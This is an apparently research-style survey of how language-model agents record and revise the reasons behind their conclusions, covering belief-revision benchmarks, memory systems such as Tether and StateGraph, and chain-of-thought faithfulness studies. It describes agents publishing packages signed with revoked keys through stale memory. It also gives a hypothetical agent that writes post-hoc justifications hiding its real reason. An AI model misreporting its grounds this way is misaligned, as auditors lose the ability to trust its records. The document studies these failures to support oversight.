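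They suggested four extensions. Adding the question's context to each statement would make the statements less ambiguous, and a person could use the graph to find and correct the points where the model is least certain. They also proposed keeping a single graph across many questions, which later systems have done by maintaining it outside the model, as the next section describes. Finally, they suggested feeding the repairs back into the model, for example by editing its weights so that it gives a new output for a given input. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* explains that this is hard because, even for a simple new fact, it can be difficult to specify what else should change. Someone who edits the model to say that the key is invalid must also decide whether to change its beliefs about every package signed with that key, so they need the support graph before making the edit.

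### How well models revise

REFLEX repairs beliefs that conflict at a single moment. For a record of revisions, it matters more whether a model changes the right answers when new information arrives. *AGM-Bench* (2026) turns the rationality postulates into 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios and tests seven models on them. The models include o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025 and specially trained to reason step by step.

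All seven models usually accepted the new information (Success) and did not contradict themselves (Consistency), but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. The benchmark tests repeated revisions with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. In these tests, the models showed severe inertia, keeping information after it was retracted, and collateral damage, giving up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. In the package review, a model with inertia would keep P after the key was revoked, and a model with collateral damage would give up N along with S.

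A model that scores high on Success may also revise its beliefs in response to forged notices. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) examines this risk by testing whether models update their beliefs only in response to formal evidence.

The result for Inclusion also needs careful reading, because *AGM-Bench* describes the postulate as minimal change, but it only limits what an agent may add. When new information contradicts the old beliefs, the postulate rules nothing out, because every statement follows from the two together. A model can therefore violate it only by drawing unfounded conclusions from information that fits its beliefs, for example by learning that the manual review took two days and concluding that the reviewer read every line of code. Losing N for no reason is a different fault, which the benchmark covers under Preservation. Depending on how the test items apply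 Inclusion, the violations could be unfounded conclusions or needless losses, and an observer would have to look for each in a different place.

*ReviseQA*, by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, tests belief revision more directly. Each scenario gives the model a set of facts and rules and a conclusion to judge. Seven edits then add or remove facts and rules, and the model judges the conclusion again after each one. Helwe and colleagues report that current models often fail to stay logically consistent. A later study by He and colleagues ran five models on 930 scenarios without a dependency record. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which a model answered correctly after each of the first two edits, and after all seven.

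| Model | First two edits all correct | All seven edits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 16.1% |

The last column understates how often models get individual verdicts right, because a single mistake fails the whole scenario. A model that got each verdict right 77% of the time, independently of the others, would get all seven right in about 16% of scenarios, the same share as GPT-4o. Even so, an auditor cannot rely on a record that matches the model's answers after three edits out of four.

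Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant facts. When He and colleagues used a simple search to select 22 statements from the edited text, GPT-4o completed 24.2% of the scenarios. Conversation length also seems to matter. They cite an experiment by Laban and colleagues with more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models performed 39% worse on average when a task was spread over several turns, and they often failed to revise a wrong assumption that later turns contradicted.

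A model may also fail these scenarios because the logic is too hard. To separate this difficulty from a failure to revise, *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) asks the same question before and after a single edit to the premises. The edit adds support for the conclusion, adds a fact that defeats it, removes its support, or adds something irrelevant. Qwen3-1.7B answered 66.7% of the questions correctly before the edit and 46.7% after it. When its first answer was correct but the edit required a different one, it kept the first answer 60% of the time.

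The breakdown by type of edit is more useful than the averages. The same model was always right when the edit added support, and always wrong when it removed support or added a defeating fact. Those failures are a particular problem for a dependency record, whose main purpose is to show what happens when support disappears. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" after every edit. It therefore scored perfectly on removed support, where "uncertain" happened to be correct, even though it had not revised anything.

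Phi-4-mini did much better, scoring 95% before the edit and 85% after it, but it sometimes changed its answer after an irrelevant edit. Dhanda used only 30 questions for the two smaller models and 20 for Phi-4-mini and the larger Qwen3-4B, so a single question moves the latter two models' scores by five percentage points. The experiment shows that the failure exists, but its samples are too small to show how common it is.

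Whether newer models do better depends on the test. GPT-4o clearly outperformed the four smaller models on *ReviseQA*. In *AGM-Bench*, the two reasoning models were better at single revisions, but their performance fell faster than ordinary chat models' did as the number of revisions grew. The models named in these tests all date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. They are still a reason for a team to test its own model this way before trusting the graph.

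### What the graph describes when answers do not follow it

The package review shows how such a test could work. The team withdraws a in the record, tells the model the same thing, and asks it about S, N and P in three wordings each. The graph predicts that the model will stop affirming S and P (six answers) but still affirm N (three answers). The team then restores a and withdraws c, and the graph predicts that all nine answers will be affirmative, because the manual review still supports N. This second half tests whether the model keeps conclusions it should keep, which a test of its reaction to bad news alone would miss.

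If the answers do not match these predictions, the graph describes only the program around the model. The record would then show that the agent no longer believes P while the model still tended to answer as if P were true, and an outsider who relied on the record would expect the wrong behaviour. A good match would show that the answers follow the graph, at least for these wordings, but not that the recorded reasons produced them.

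How much a mismatch matters depends on what controls the agent's actions. If a program publishes a package only when the graph accepts P, the model's lingering confidence in the key does no harm at that step, and the record describes what controls publication. If the model itself decides and another program fills in the graph alongside it, the record shows what a careful reasoner would have concluded from the same premises, but the model may have ignored that conclusion.

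Many designs fall between the two. A program updates the graph and passes the result to the model as text, and the model then decides. The *ReviseQA* results are a reason for caution, because the models could read the edited premises and still often gave the wrong verdict. A team using such a design should at least check each decision against the graph and stop the agent when the decision conflicts with it.

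### Holding the system to what it has said

An observer may not need to know what the model believes. The customers who installed the package on Tuesday relied on a published verdict and the grounds given for it. If those grounds turn out to be unsound, someone has to withdraw the verdict, whatever computation produced it, and warn the customers. Similarly, a supplier who certifies a part is responsible for the certificate, and nobody has to establish what the supplier privately thought.

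The system designed by He and colleagues keeps a list of each participant's public commitments. In the dispute over the shared editor, Bob's list includes arguments for and against the chosen design, but the decision appears only on Alice's. That decision assumed there would be no long-running documents. If the company later confirms that there will be, a search of the dependencies returns the decision for review, and Bob's objection is still there to consult. The system also models participants' beliefs, which it infers from what they say, but when it checks whether a new statement still has support, it consults only the recorded dependencies and the current status of each entry.

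This also settles the case of the model that said yes to both questions about the key. If both answers were official, the model has made incompatible commitments and must withdraw one. If one was official and the other was a remark in a test session, the official answer stands, and the remark is evidence that the model is unreliable. The record therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which statements and actions count as commitments, so that the operator can't disown an inconvenient answer by calling it casual.

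Commitments are less useful for predicting what an agent will do. Suppose a customer wants to know whether the agent would clear next month's release if someone disguised a revoked key as a new one. The agent has made no commitment about that case, so the customer has to rely on the model's dispositions, which can only be learned by testing. The same is true when an operator moves the model into another product without the program that held it to its record. An old commitment may still bind the operator, but it no longer affects the model's answers.

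## Building the graph from ordinary language

An observer can hold a system to its commitments only by knowing what each one is based on, and people rarely spell this out in conversation. For example, when an engineer writes "scan's clean, and Sam went through it by hand as well, so we're good", the reader has to work out that the message contains two premises and a conclusion.

In several systems published in 2026, a language model reads the text and proposes propositions and links, and ordinary code stores them, updates their status and searches them. The code is predictable, so its designers can prove that it handles the stored graph correctly, but they cannot prove that the model read the text correctly. If the model takes Sam's review to be about another package, the graph will be wrong, and so may the conclusions the code draws from it, even though the code works as designed. An observer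 therefore needs to know both how well the code handles a correct graph and how often the model produces one.

### Eight operations on a conversation

He and colleagues use a language model, which they call the interpreter, to translate each utterance into one or more of eight operations. The examples here are from the package review.

| Operation | Example | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The scan found nothing." | Adds an active entry with no supports |
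| Hypothesize | "So there's no known vulnerability." | Adds an active entry and lists its supports |
| Support | "The manual review found nothing either." | Adds new evidence to the supports of an existing entry |
| Undermine | "That scan may be out of date." | Marks the target as weakened |
| Revise | "No, there is a known flaw." | Marks the target as abandoned |
| Expand awareness | "It could also be a problem with the mirror." | Adds a possibility that nobody had considered |
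| Resolve | "Agreed, we publish." | Marks an entry as resolved, by agreement or on someone's authority |
| Question | "Has anyone checked the key?" | Adds an open question and asserts nothing |

Entries are in good standing if they are active or resolved, but not if they are weakened or abandoned. To check a new statement, the program starts from the entry that matches it and follows the links back to everything it rests on, directly or indirectly. The statement is "grounded" if every entry along the way is in good standing. To find what a withdrawn premise affects, the program follows the links in the other direction and returns every entry it reaches, which He and colleagues call the affected set. Neither search needs a language model, and each takes time at most proportional to the size of the record.

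Checking that a statement is grounded shows that nobody has withdrawn anything it rests on, but not that anyone has established it. A hypothesis is active from the moment someone proposes it, so after an engineer says "could be a retry loop", the unqualified statement "there is a retry loop" passes the check until somebody objects. The proofs also assume that the program has matched the statement to the right entry. If it matches "safe to ship" to S instead of P, its answer is about the signature.

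The labels can also mislead. When the owner revokes the key and the team withdraws a, the program reports S and P as affected but leaves both marked as active. Only the backward search shows that they have lost their support.

### When every support has to stand

The backward search fails if any entry it reaches is out of standing. This rule is right for S, which needs both a and b, but wrong for N. The team first derives N from the scan, so N's list of supports is {c}. When someone mentions the manual review, the support operation adds d to that list, making it {c, d}. If someone then withdraws c because the scan is out of date, the search from N reaches c and fails. N and P both count as ungrounded, even though the review alone is enough to support N.

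He and colleagues prove that the affected set contains exactly the entries with a path to the withdrawn premise. They also say the system flags exactly the conclusions that lose support. The two descriptions match only if every recorded support is necessary.

Under this rule, extra evidence makes a claim more likely to fail. Suppose a claim has four independent pieces of evidence, each sufficient on its own and each with a 90% chance of still standing in a year. The chance that at least one still stands is 99.99%, but the check requires all four, and the chance of that is about 66%.

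The shared-editor scenario has this problem. The design Alice chooses rests on four recorded reasons: it works with the team's editing software, it allows offline editing, it fits the existing servers, and it suits the current use. The team had asked only for live editing within six weeks, and offline editing came up later as an advantage. If the user research behind that advantage proved mistaken, the check would report the whole decision as ungrounded.

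The record also has no way to restore an entry. Suppose an advisory leads the team to abandon N and then turns out to concern an older release. Someone has to assert N again, and the program stores it as a new entry, but P still points to the old one. Linking P to the new N doesn't help, because none of the eight operations removes a link, so the search still reaches the abandoned entry. The team has to assert P again too.

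Storing the supports of N as two separate sets would solve the problem of alternative reasons, and a program could still search them in linear time. But interpreting the text would become harder. "The manual review found nothing either" leaves unclear whether the review would be enough without the scan, so the interpreter would have to guess or ask. Until a system records this, its affected set is only a list of conclusions to recheck, like the result of any forward search.

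### Structured updates and raw text

He and colleagues ran their system in some cases on structured updates, which it could process without a language model, and in others on raw text, from which GPT-4o had to produce every update. The figures below come from the runs with structured updates.

They used ReviseQA and a part of MemoryAgentBench that tests whether a system keeps its facts current. In the MemoryAgentBench test, the system receives between 455 and 18,332 numbered facts, 35–40% of which are replaced by later ones, and must give the current values. Some questions require a single fact and others a chain of facts. The table compares the percentage of correct answers when a model receives plain text search results and when it receives evidence selected using the record.

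| Model | ReviseQA, all seven edits: search | With record | Single fact: search | With record | Chain of facts: search | With record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9 | 20.2 | 46.3 | 97.5 | 4.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 76.0 | 94.3 | 8.3 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 28.3 | 31.2 | 91.7 | 98.3 | 8.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.3 | 15.7 | 70.8 | 97.0 | 6.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 24.2 | 34.8 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 13.0 | 73.8 |

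The smaller gains on ReviseQA are understandable, because the model still has to reason from the premises it receives. On MemoryAgentBench, accuracy on single facts rises from 46–95% to 94–98%. In a control experiment where the same text search covered only the facts still in force, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 98.0% of the single-fact questions and 22.8% of the chained ones. Removing outdated facts was enough to produce the single-fact gain, while following links between facts produced most of the gain on chained questions. But these links connect facts that share a name, such as the fact linking a sport to its country and the fact linking that country to its capital. They are not justifications, so the benchmark barely tests whether the system withdraws the right conclusions.

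The raw-text results are close to these. On ReviseQA, scores differed by at most 2.3 percentage points after two edits and 1.9 after seven. On MemoryAgentBench, He and colleagues tested only three models on the two shorter streams, where scores differed by at most 1.5 points.

In both benchmarks, however, the text is easy to read because each fact is a short sentence, and the edits in ReviseQA are explicit. GPT-4o registered a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that removed a relevant premise. The conversation that He and colleagues wrote, in which three engineers trace a chain of failures, was harder. At the four turns where a claim changed status or a new idea came up, GPT-4o identified every operation correctly 50% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 30% of the time, although the prompt included the current state of the record. Both are older models, and these are rough estimates from five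 runs over four turns. The test scored the operations but not the links.

A third benchmark, BEAM, contains 20 long conversations on everyday topics and has no structured updates. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. The system averaged 0.249 and plain search 0.202 when the conversation had later revised a premise behind the answer. When no premise had been revised, the system averaged 0.347 and plain search 0.353. As expected, the system's advantage appears only where a premise was revised, but it is far smaller than on the numbered facts.

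He and colleagues also tested retraction on its own, using case files whose links the benchmark supplies. Following the links one step from a withdrawn premise found the right set of dependents in 13 of 64 scenarios, and following them to the end found it in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read only the relevant chain, and 61 when it read the whole file. Writing the links down is harder than following them, which a language model can do quite well and code can do in under a microsecond, with the same decision every time.

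This reading also uses most of the tokens. For the shortest stream of facts, the interpreter used 96,600 tokens, about 16 times the length of the stream. It took about 16 questions before the system used fewer tokens than rereading the whole stream for each question.

### Why a memory of true statements misleads

When a conversation fits into a model's input, the model can at least see both the failure and the conclusion that depended on it. An agent that works over many sessions may never see them together. Wang and colleagues, whose agents published libraries signed with a revoked key, give a general argument for why this happens:

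1. For each request, the agent sees only a small selection of its stored records, chosen for their relevance to the request.
2. It sees each record exactly as the memory stored it.
3. A notice of failure usually names only the thing that failed. The advisory names the key and not the package.
4. A request to publish the package can therefore bring up the same records whether or not the memory holds the advisory.
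5. An agent that sees the same records in both situations will make the same decision in both, or choose with the same probabilities.
6. Publishing is unsafe if the key has failed, and holding the package back is wrong if it hasn't. Only a new check is right in both situations, and checks are what the memory was supposed to save.

The conclusion follows if the selected records are the same. How often they are depends on the memory, so Wang and colleagues measured it. In 975 cases, an agent with a memory of separate facts saw an outdated "passed" for an object with a failed item upstream, and decided without checking. In 657 of these cases, none of the records it saw mentioned the failed item, and it published 645 of the objects. In the other 318, at least one record mentioned the failed item, and the agent still published 199. Better retrieval would therefore solve only part of the problem,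 because the agent also has to piece together the chain from the records it sees.

The agent did worse farther from the failure, publishing 55% of failing objects one step away and 71% of those three or more steps away.

The argument shows that something has to change either which records the agent sees or what those records contain. It doesn't prove that a memory needs links, since suspending every stored verdict after any failure also works, though it takes more checks.

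### Writing links early and using them later

Wang and colleagues' own system, Tether, records links between a verdict and the things it depends on when the agent reaches the verdict, and uses those links when the agent next needs it. They designed it this way because those things are usually in view when the agent reaches the verdict, for example in a build log the user has just pasted, but the verdict is usually out of view when one of them fails weeks later.

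After each session, a language model called the writer reads the transcript and a few related records, then stores new facts and verdicts with their links. For example, the verdict for a library might list version 3 of a model, and the verdict for that model might list version 4 of a key.

Before the agent sees any records, a program searches the whole store. It treats a version as bad if the version's own verdict is negative or unsettled, or if a higher version of the same object is mentioned in the store. If a passing verdict depends on a bad version, directly or indirectly, the program shows that verdict as unsettled. The agent then sees no valid verdict and runs the check again.

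This is how agents with Tether published 0.3% of the objects downstream of a failure instead of 62%, with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Agents using two existing memory systems, A-Mem and Graphiti, published about 9% of these objects, but the figure was that low only because they distrusted what they read and rechecked most objects.

The rule about higher versions is deliberately cautious, because an older version may still be sound. It suspended 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct, and the agent has to recheck each of these every time it needs it.

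Tether treats all supports as jointly required, which is accurate in its simulated world, where an object passes only if everything it rests on passes. In the package review, it would suspend N when the scan fails, even though the manual review is enough to support it. This error does less harm than it would in a system that reports the conclusion as unsupported, because the agent only has to run one more check.

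Tether also keeps reported failures separate from their consequences, which it recomputes at each reading. When Wang and colleagues stored the consequences permanently instead, the share of unsafe publications rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The writer then read unsettled verdicts that no session had stated, and omitted real failures more often. The separation also helps an auditor distinguish what someone reported from what the program inferred. But to see what the agent saw in session 29, the auditor has to rebuild the store as it was then and rerun the search.

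In VeriGraph, published in June 2026, a data analysis agent similarly writes an evidence graph as it works. Nobody has to recover the links from a transcript afterward, but the graph is the agent's own account of what it did.

### When links and verdicts arrive separately

Tether's good results depend on the relation and the verdict appearing in the same session. In real projects, someone may explain in March which key signs which library and not ask for verification until April. Wang and colleagues built a version of their test with such gaps.

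| When the user states the relation | Links recovered | Unsafe publications downstream of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| Earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| Later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The writer recorded no false links in any of these conditions, so missing links caused all the damage. The agents published 1 of 370 failing objects when the chain to the failure was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

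When the relation came before the verdict, the writer recorded all 274 links whose relation was among the records it could see, and none of the 52 whose relation wasn't. This is the same limited view that the locality argument describes for the agent. When the relation came after, the writer had to add the link to an existing verdict. It could see that verdict in 236 cases but added the link in only 162. Its instructions were to update a verdict when its standing changes, and learning what a verdict rests on does not change its standing. Better instructions or separate storage for relations might recover some of the lost links.

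The writer can also miss the failure itself. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, which missed 1.7% of the failures that users mentioned in passing. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed 22% and also recovered fewer links. With Qwen as the writer, agents published 30% of the objects downstream of a failure, compared with 78% for separate facts.

Wang and colleagues also used real security advisories for software written in Go, together with the files in which libraries declare what they require. The files were easy to read, and the writer recovered 332 of 334 links. The advisories were harder. The writer recorded the failure every time a user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, but for only 1 advisory in 12 when the user mentioned it while asking for something else. In those requests, the text gave only a range of affected versions. The agents then published 67%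 of the directly affected versions. They published none of the libraries and services that depended on those versions, but only because a higher version already in the store had triggered the cautious rule. Without that rule, they published 54% of these libraries and services.

Under these conditions, A-Mem and Graphiti were safer than Tether. When relations and verdicts arrived separately, they published only 2–3% of failing objects downstream, and their agents checked nearly everything. A team that can't tolerate a single bad release should also check nearly everything until it has measured how many links its writer misses.

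### What propagation adds when the links are given

*PACMI* does not address how to extract links from text, because annotators supply them. Its benchmark has 100 cases. Each case contains six memories, three of which form a chain in which a fact supports a claim and a decision uses that claim. New evidence then replaces the fact. The system marks the fact as superseded, the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical, and answers three questions about the case.

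The full system made 3 errors on the 300 questions. Without propagation, when only the fact itself changed status, it made 11. A standard test for paired results gives p = 0.0574, meaning that if propagation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold. The p-value also implies that the two versions failed on different questions, so propagation corrected all 11 errors but introduced 3 new ones. If it had corrected 8 and introduced none, p would have been about 0.008.

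The result is therefore consistent with either a useful effect or no effect. The benchmark makes an effect hard to detect because the answering model receives five entries from a store that holds only six memories and the new evidence. The model saw the new evidence 98.7% of the time and could often work out the consequences itself. It would have fewer chances to do so with a store of thousands of memories. The locality argument applies when the model doesn't see the new evidence, which *PACMI* hardly tests.

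The experiment also can't show whether propagation withdraws too much, because every case has the same chain and none has a second reason that would still support the claim. The system labelled all the downstream memories correctly, but the correct labels follow directly from the links it was given, so this confirms only that the code works. The experiment doesn't test whether a model could extract those links.

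Removing other parts of the system had a clearer effect. One part checks whether a question assumes something outdated, such as a request for restaurants near the user's former home. Without this check, errors on the 100 such questions rose from 3 to 50. When the system didn't keep superseded facts, accuracy on questions about the past fell from 100% to 36%.

### Testing each link with a question

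When nobody supplies the links, a system has to work out whether one belief supports another or is merely related to it. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which tests each proposed link with a counterfactual question. In the paper's example, an agent is about to schedule a review for 3 pm on Friday, which it believes is feasible because the user is free that afternoon. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The flight directly contradicts only the belief that the user is free, so an agent whose memory corrects only contradicted facts would still consider the review feasible and book it.

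StateGraph first collects pairs of statements that might be linked, for example because they concern the same event or because the user said "since" or "so we can". For each pair, it asks a model whether the second statement would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. If the answer is no, the link is strict. If the first statement contributes but the second could still hold without it, the link is weak. If losing the first statement makes no difference to the second, StateGraph discards the link.

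When a premise fails, the system looks for other support before it withdraws anything. A conclusion connected to the premise by a strict link becomes stale only if no independent support remains, and one connected by a weak link becomes uncertain. StateGraph can therefore handle the case that the backward search of He and colleagues cannot. If the scan fails but the review stands, N stays current.

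The grading creates a different problem when both checks fail. Suppose the scan and the review are both known when StateGraph tests the links. N would still have support if either one were lost, so the links from c and d are both weak. If c and d then both fail, N has no support left, but the published algorithm marks it only as uncertain. The algorithm also follows consequences only through strict links, so it stops at N and leaves P marked as current. A separate check of premises before the agent acts may still catch this error in the graph.

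This happens because "weak" covers both evidence that only contributes to a conclusion and evidence that is sufficient but replaceable. If StateGraph had graded both links as strict, the search for other support would have given the right result in both cases. The outcome can also depend on timing, because the system grades the link from c as strict if it tests the link before anyone has done the manual review.

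Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases that they wrote themselves. The score combines how many of the statements needing revision the system found with how many of its revisions were necessary. StateGraph beat their own reimplementation of a competing system by 6.9 percentage points one step from the change, and by 26.0 points at three or more steps. A lead that grows with distance is what one would expect if the links help, but 50 cases is a small sample. Tether, *PACMI* and StateGraph also share a first author, so their results are weaker evidence than three independent sets would be. Each team also built the benchmark that isolates the problem its system addresses.

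### How extraction errors add up

A withdrawal reaches a distant conclusion only if the record contains every link on the way. If a model recovers each link with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a path of five links survives with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Even though the model gets 19 out of 20 links right, nearly a quarter of five-link paths would be broken. To keep 95% of them intact, it would have to recover about 99% of the links. In the package review, the path from the key to P has only two links, so it would be intact about 90% of the time.

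Real errors are not independent. Tether's writer lost every link whose relation lay outside its view, so its losses tend to cluster. If each of the five links has a 95% chance of surviving, the chance that all five survive can be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how the errors overlap. Clustered errors leave more paths intact but also leave some parts of the record with hardly any links, which an average recovery rate does not show.

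The system also has to record the failure. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered 93.1% of the links, and 78% of the failures that users mentioned in passing. If these errors were independent, the graph would connect a failure mentioned in passing to a conclusion five links away about 55% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of missing links directly by deleting some at random from Tether's store. With 5%, 10% and 20% of the links gone, agents published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the objects downstream of a failure. At each distance d, the results were close to

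(unsafe rate without any links) × (1 − (1 − p)^d),

where p is the share of deleted links. The second factor is the probability that at least one link on the path is missing. When that happens, the agent does about as badly as if it had no links at all.

False links did much less harm. Adding false links equal to 20% of the recorded ones raised checks on unaffected objects from 0.15 to 0.30 per object but did not change the share of unsafe publications. On this evidence, a designer should tell the writer to record a link whenever in doubt.

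That advice holds only where every link is a necessary support and a new check takes little effort. The ledger of Kumar and colleagues allows a conclusion to have alternative reasons, and false links did serious damage there because a false alternative keeps a conclusion in place after its real support is gone. The harm from a false link therefore depends on whether it is recorded as a necessary support or an alternative one.

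| Error | In a set of reasons that are all necessary | Among alternative reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | The conclusion stays after a necessary reason fails | The system withdraws the conclusion although another reason supports it |
| False link | The system withdraws the conclusion when something irrelevant fails | The conclusion stays because of something that doesn't support it |

If the interpreter misses the link from a to S, the agent may publish a package signed with a revoked key. If it misses the link from d to N, the agent may do no worse than hold back a sound package after the scan fails. Recording joint reasons as alternatives, or alternatives as joint reasons, has similar effects.

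A needless withdrawal can also take a lot of work to undo. An agent can repeat a signature check in seconds, but not a design decision that took the team two weeks of discussion. Agents allowed only a limited number of checks can also end up holding back sound packages.

False links are easier for an auditor to find than missing ones. If the record stores the sentence behind each link, the auditor can check a sample to see whether each sentence supports its link. To find a missing link, someone has to read the original conversation and notice a relation that the record doesn't contain. Planted tests can help. For example, the team mentions in an ordinary message that a test package uses a certain key, has the agent verify the package, and mentions in a later session that the key has failed. If the agent still treats the package as verified, the system has missed either the relation or the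 failure, and the auditor can look in the store to see which.

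## Whether the recorded reasons are the ones that produced the answer

Suppose planted tests find no missing links in the package review, and an auditor confirms that every recorded link is sound. The record gives S and N as the grounds for P, with the four premises beneath them. The agent may still have decided to publish because a senior engineer wanted the release out that day, and filled in the record afterwards. A record is faithful only if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the conclusion, so this one would be unfaithful even though its graph is correct.

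Most of the evidence on faithfulness concerns chains of thought, the steps a language model writes out before it answers. A dependency record that an agent fills in itself is the same kind of text with more structure, so the findings are a reasonable guide to its faithfulness.

### Three meanings of one arrow

An arrow from step A to step B can stand for any of three relations:

- Logical support: A, perhaps together with other steps, is enough for accepting B.
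- Textual effect: the text of A changed what the model wrote in B.
- Internal transmission: a computation inside the network carried A's content into B.

If the agent writes down S, reads it back and derives P from it, all three hold. But each can also hold without the other two.

In the case of the senior engineer, the agent first settles on publishing and then writes a correct proof of P from the four premises. S supports P, but the agent did not use S to reach its verdict and would have reached the same verdict without it.

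As an example of textual effect alone, suppose the agent prints a scan log so long that the revocation notice no longer fits into the model's input. The model clears the package, which it would not have done had it seen the notice. Printing the log changed the verdict, although the log's content does not support the verdict and the model did not use that content to reach it.

As an example of internal transmission alone, suppose the prompt mentions that the vendor is well known. The model gives this a lot of weight when judging whether the package is safe, although it doesn't prove safety. The model also writes "the vendor is well known" as one of its steps. Deleting that step doesn't change the verdict, because the model can take the same fact from the prompt.

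| Case | Does A support B? | Does deleting A's text change B? | Did A's content go into B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct proof written after the verdict was fixed | Yes | No | No |
| A long log that crowds out the revocation notice | No | Yes | No |
| The vendor's fame, also stated in the prompt | No | No | Yes |

An auditor checking whether P is well founded needs arrows showing what logically supports it. To predict what the agent will do with the next package, the auditor also needs to know what influences the agent.

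### Reading the logic off the text

The usual way to find logical support is to have a language model read the finished text and list which earlier steps each step uses. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn chains of thought into graphs this way, with steps as nodes and logical relations as edges. They then merge the graphs of five attempts at the same problem, drop links that appear in too few of them, and have a model write a new chain from what remains. The new chain may be better argued than any of the five, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer in any of them.

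Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the logical graph with what the model's predictions depend on. A language model first lists, for each step, a minimal set of earlier steps from which the step follows, given the question. This is a support set in the sense used for the package review. Liu and colleagues then measure two quantities for each step:

- D₂ is how much the model's prediction of the step changes when it sees the support set as well as the question.
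- D₁ is how much the prediction changes again when it also sees all the other earlier steps.

The unfaithfulness score is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), the share of the dependence that the listed support does not explain. Adding up the quantities over all steps gives a score for the whole response.

To test the score, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B private information that it was not to mention in its reasoning. In one condition, the information was its own earlier answer to the same question, with a note that an expert considered it correct. In another, it was an outline of the intermediate goals. The table gives average scores in percent for two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts.

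| Test set | Score | Nothing added | Answer supplied | Outline supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH | Whole response | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Final answer | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole response | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole response | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

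The listed support alone explains between 74% and 82% of the dependence in a response, so the logical graph largely matches the model's behaviour.

Giving the model the answer raised the score of the final answer on all three test sets but left the score of the whole response the same or slightly lower. This matters for the case of the senior engineer because each step of a proof can depend on the previous ones in the normal way even when the model already has its conclusion, so a measure of dependence between steps has little to detect. Both scores rose when Liu and colleagues told the model that its original answer was wrong and it changed the answer. The measure seems to work better when the hidden information pulls the model away from its own reasoning.

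The score gives each step only one support set, which is a weakness. In the package review, if the set for N is {c}, any further influence of d on N counts as unfaithful, even though the manual review is a good reason for N. The score also depends on a capable language model extracting the right graph. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that their conclusions hold across different extractors.

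Neither score had a consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct. Ling and colleagues start from the observation that models often reach correct answers through flawed steps. They gave four models the right answer to see if their reasoning would improve. When the models had to find errors in worked solutions, having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. Their written reasoning improved on one of four test sets but not consistently on the others. So an auditor can't assume that a record is sound because the verdict was right.

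### Removing and rewriting steps

To find out whether a step affected later ones, researchers remove or change it and see what happens. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this by resampling, which means having the model write the rest of its reasoning again, many times, from a chosen point. In the package review, the procedure for a single sentence would be:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and count the verdicts.
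2. Keep only the reasoning before the sentence, and let the model finish another 100 times.
3. From the second group, keep the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in that place.
4. Compare the verdicts of the two groups.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In an invented example, if the model published in 90% of runs with the sentence and 40% without it, the divergence would be about 0.75.

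The same runs give a weight for the arrow from one step, S, to a later step, P. If the model writes P in 95% of runs with S and 60% of runs without it, the weight is 0.35. This is the total effect of S on P, including any effect that passes through other steps.

Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to study 20 chains of thought by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. They found that sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. Under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, calculations had mattered most. The two results are compatible, as one of the problems shows. It asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, and the model starts by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20. The correct answer is 19,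 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Once the model considers the leading digit, the remaining arithmetic is largely determined. The forced answer changes only when the model does that arithmetic, while resampling attributes the change to the step that led to it.

If someone removes "the manual review found nothing" from the agent's reasoning, the model may write it again two sentences later. The verdict then stays the same, and the step looks unimportant even though the model depends on it. To avoid this error, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, keep removing the content until it no longer comes back, count how many attempts this takes, and only then measure the effect.

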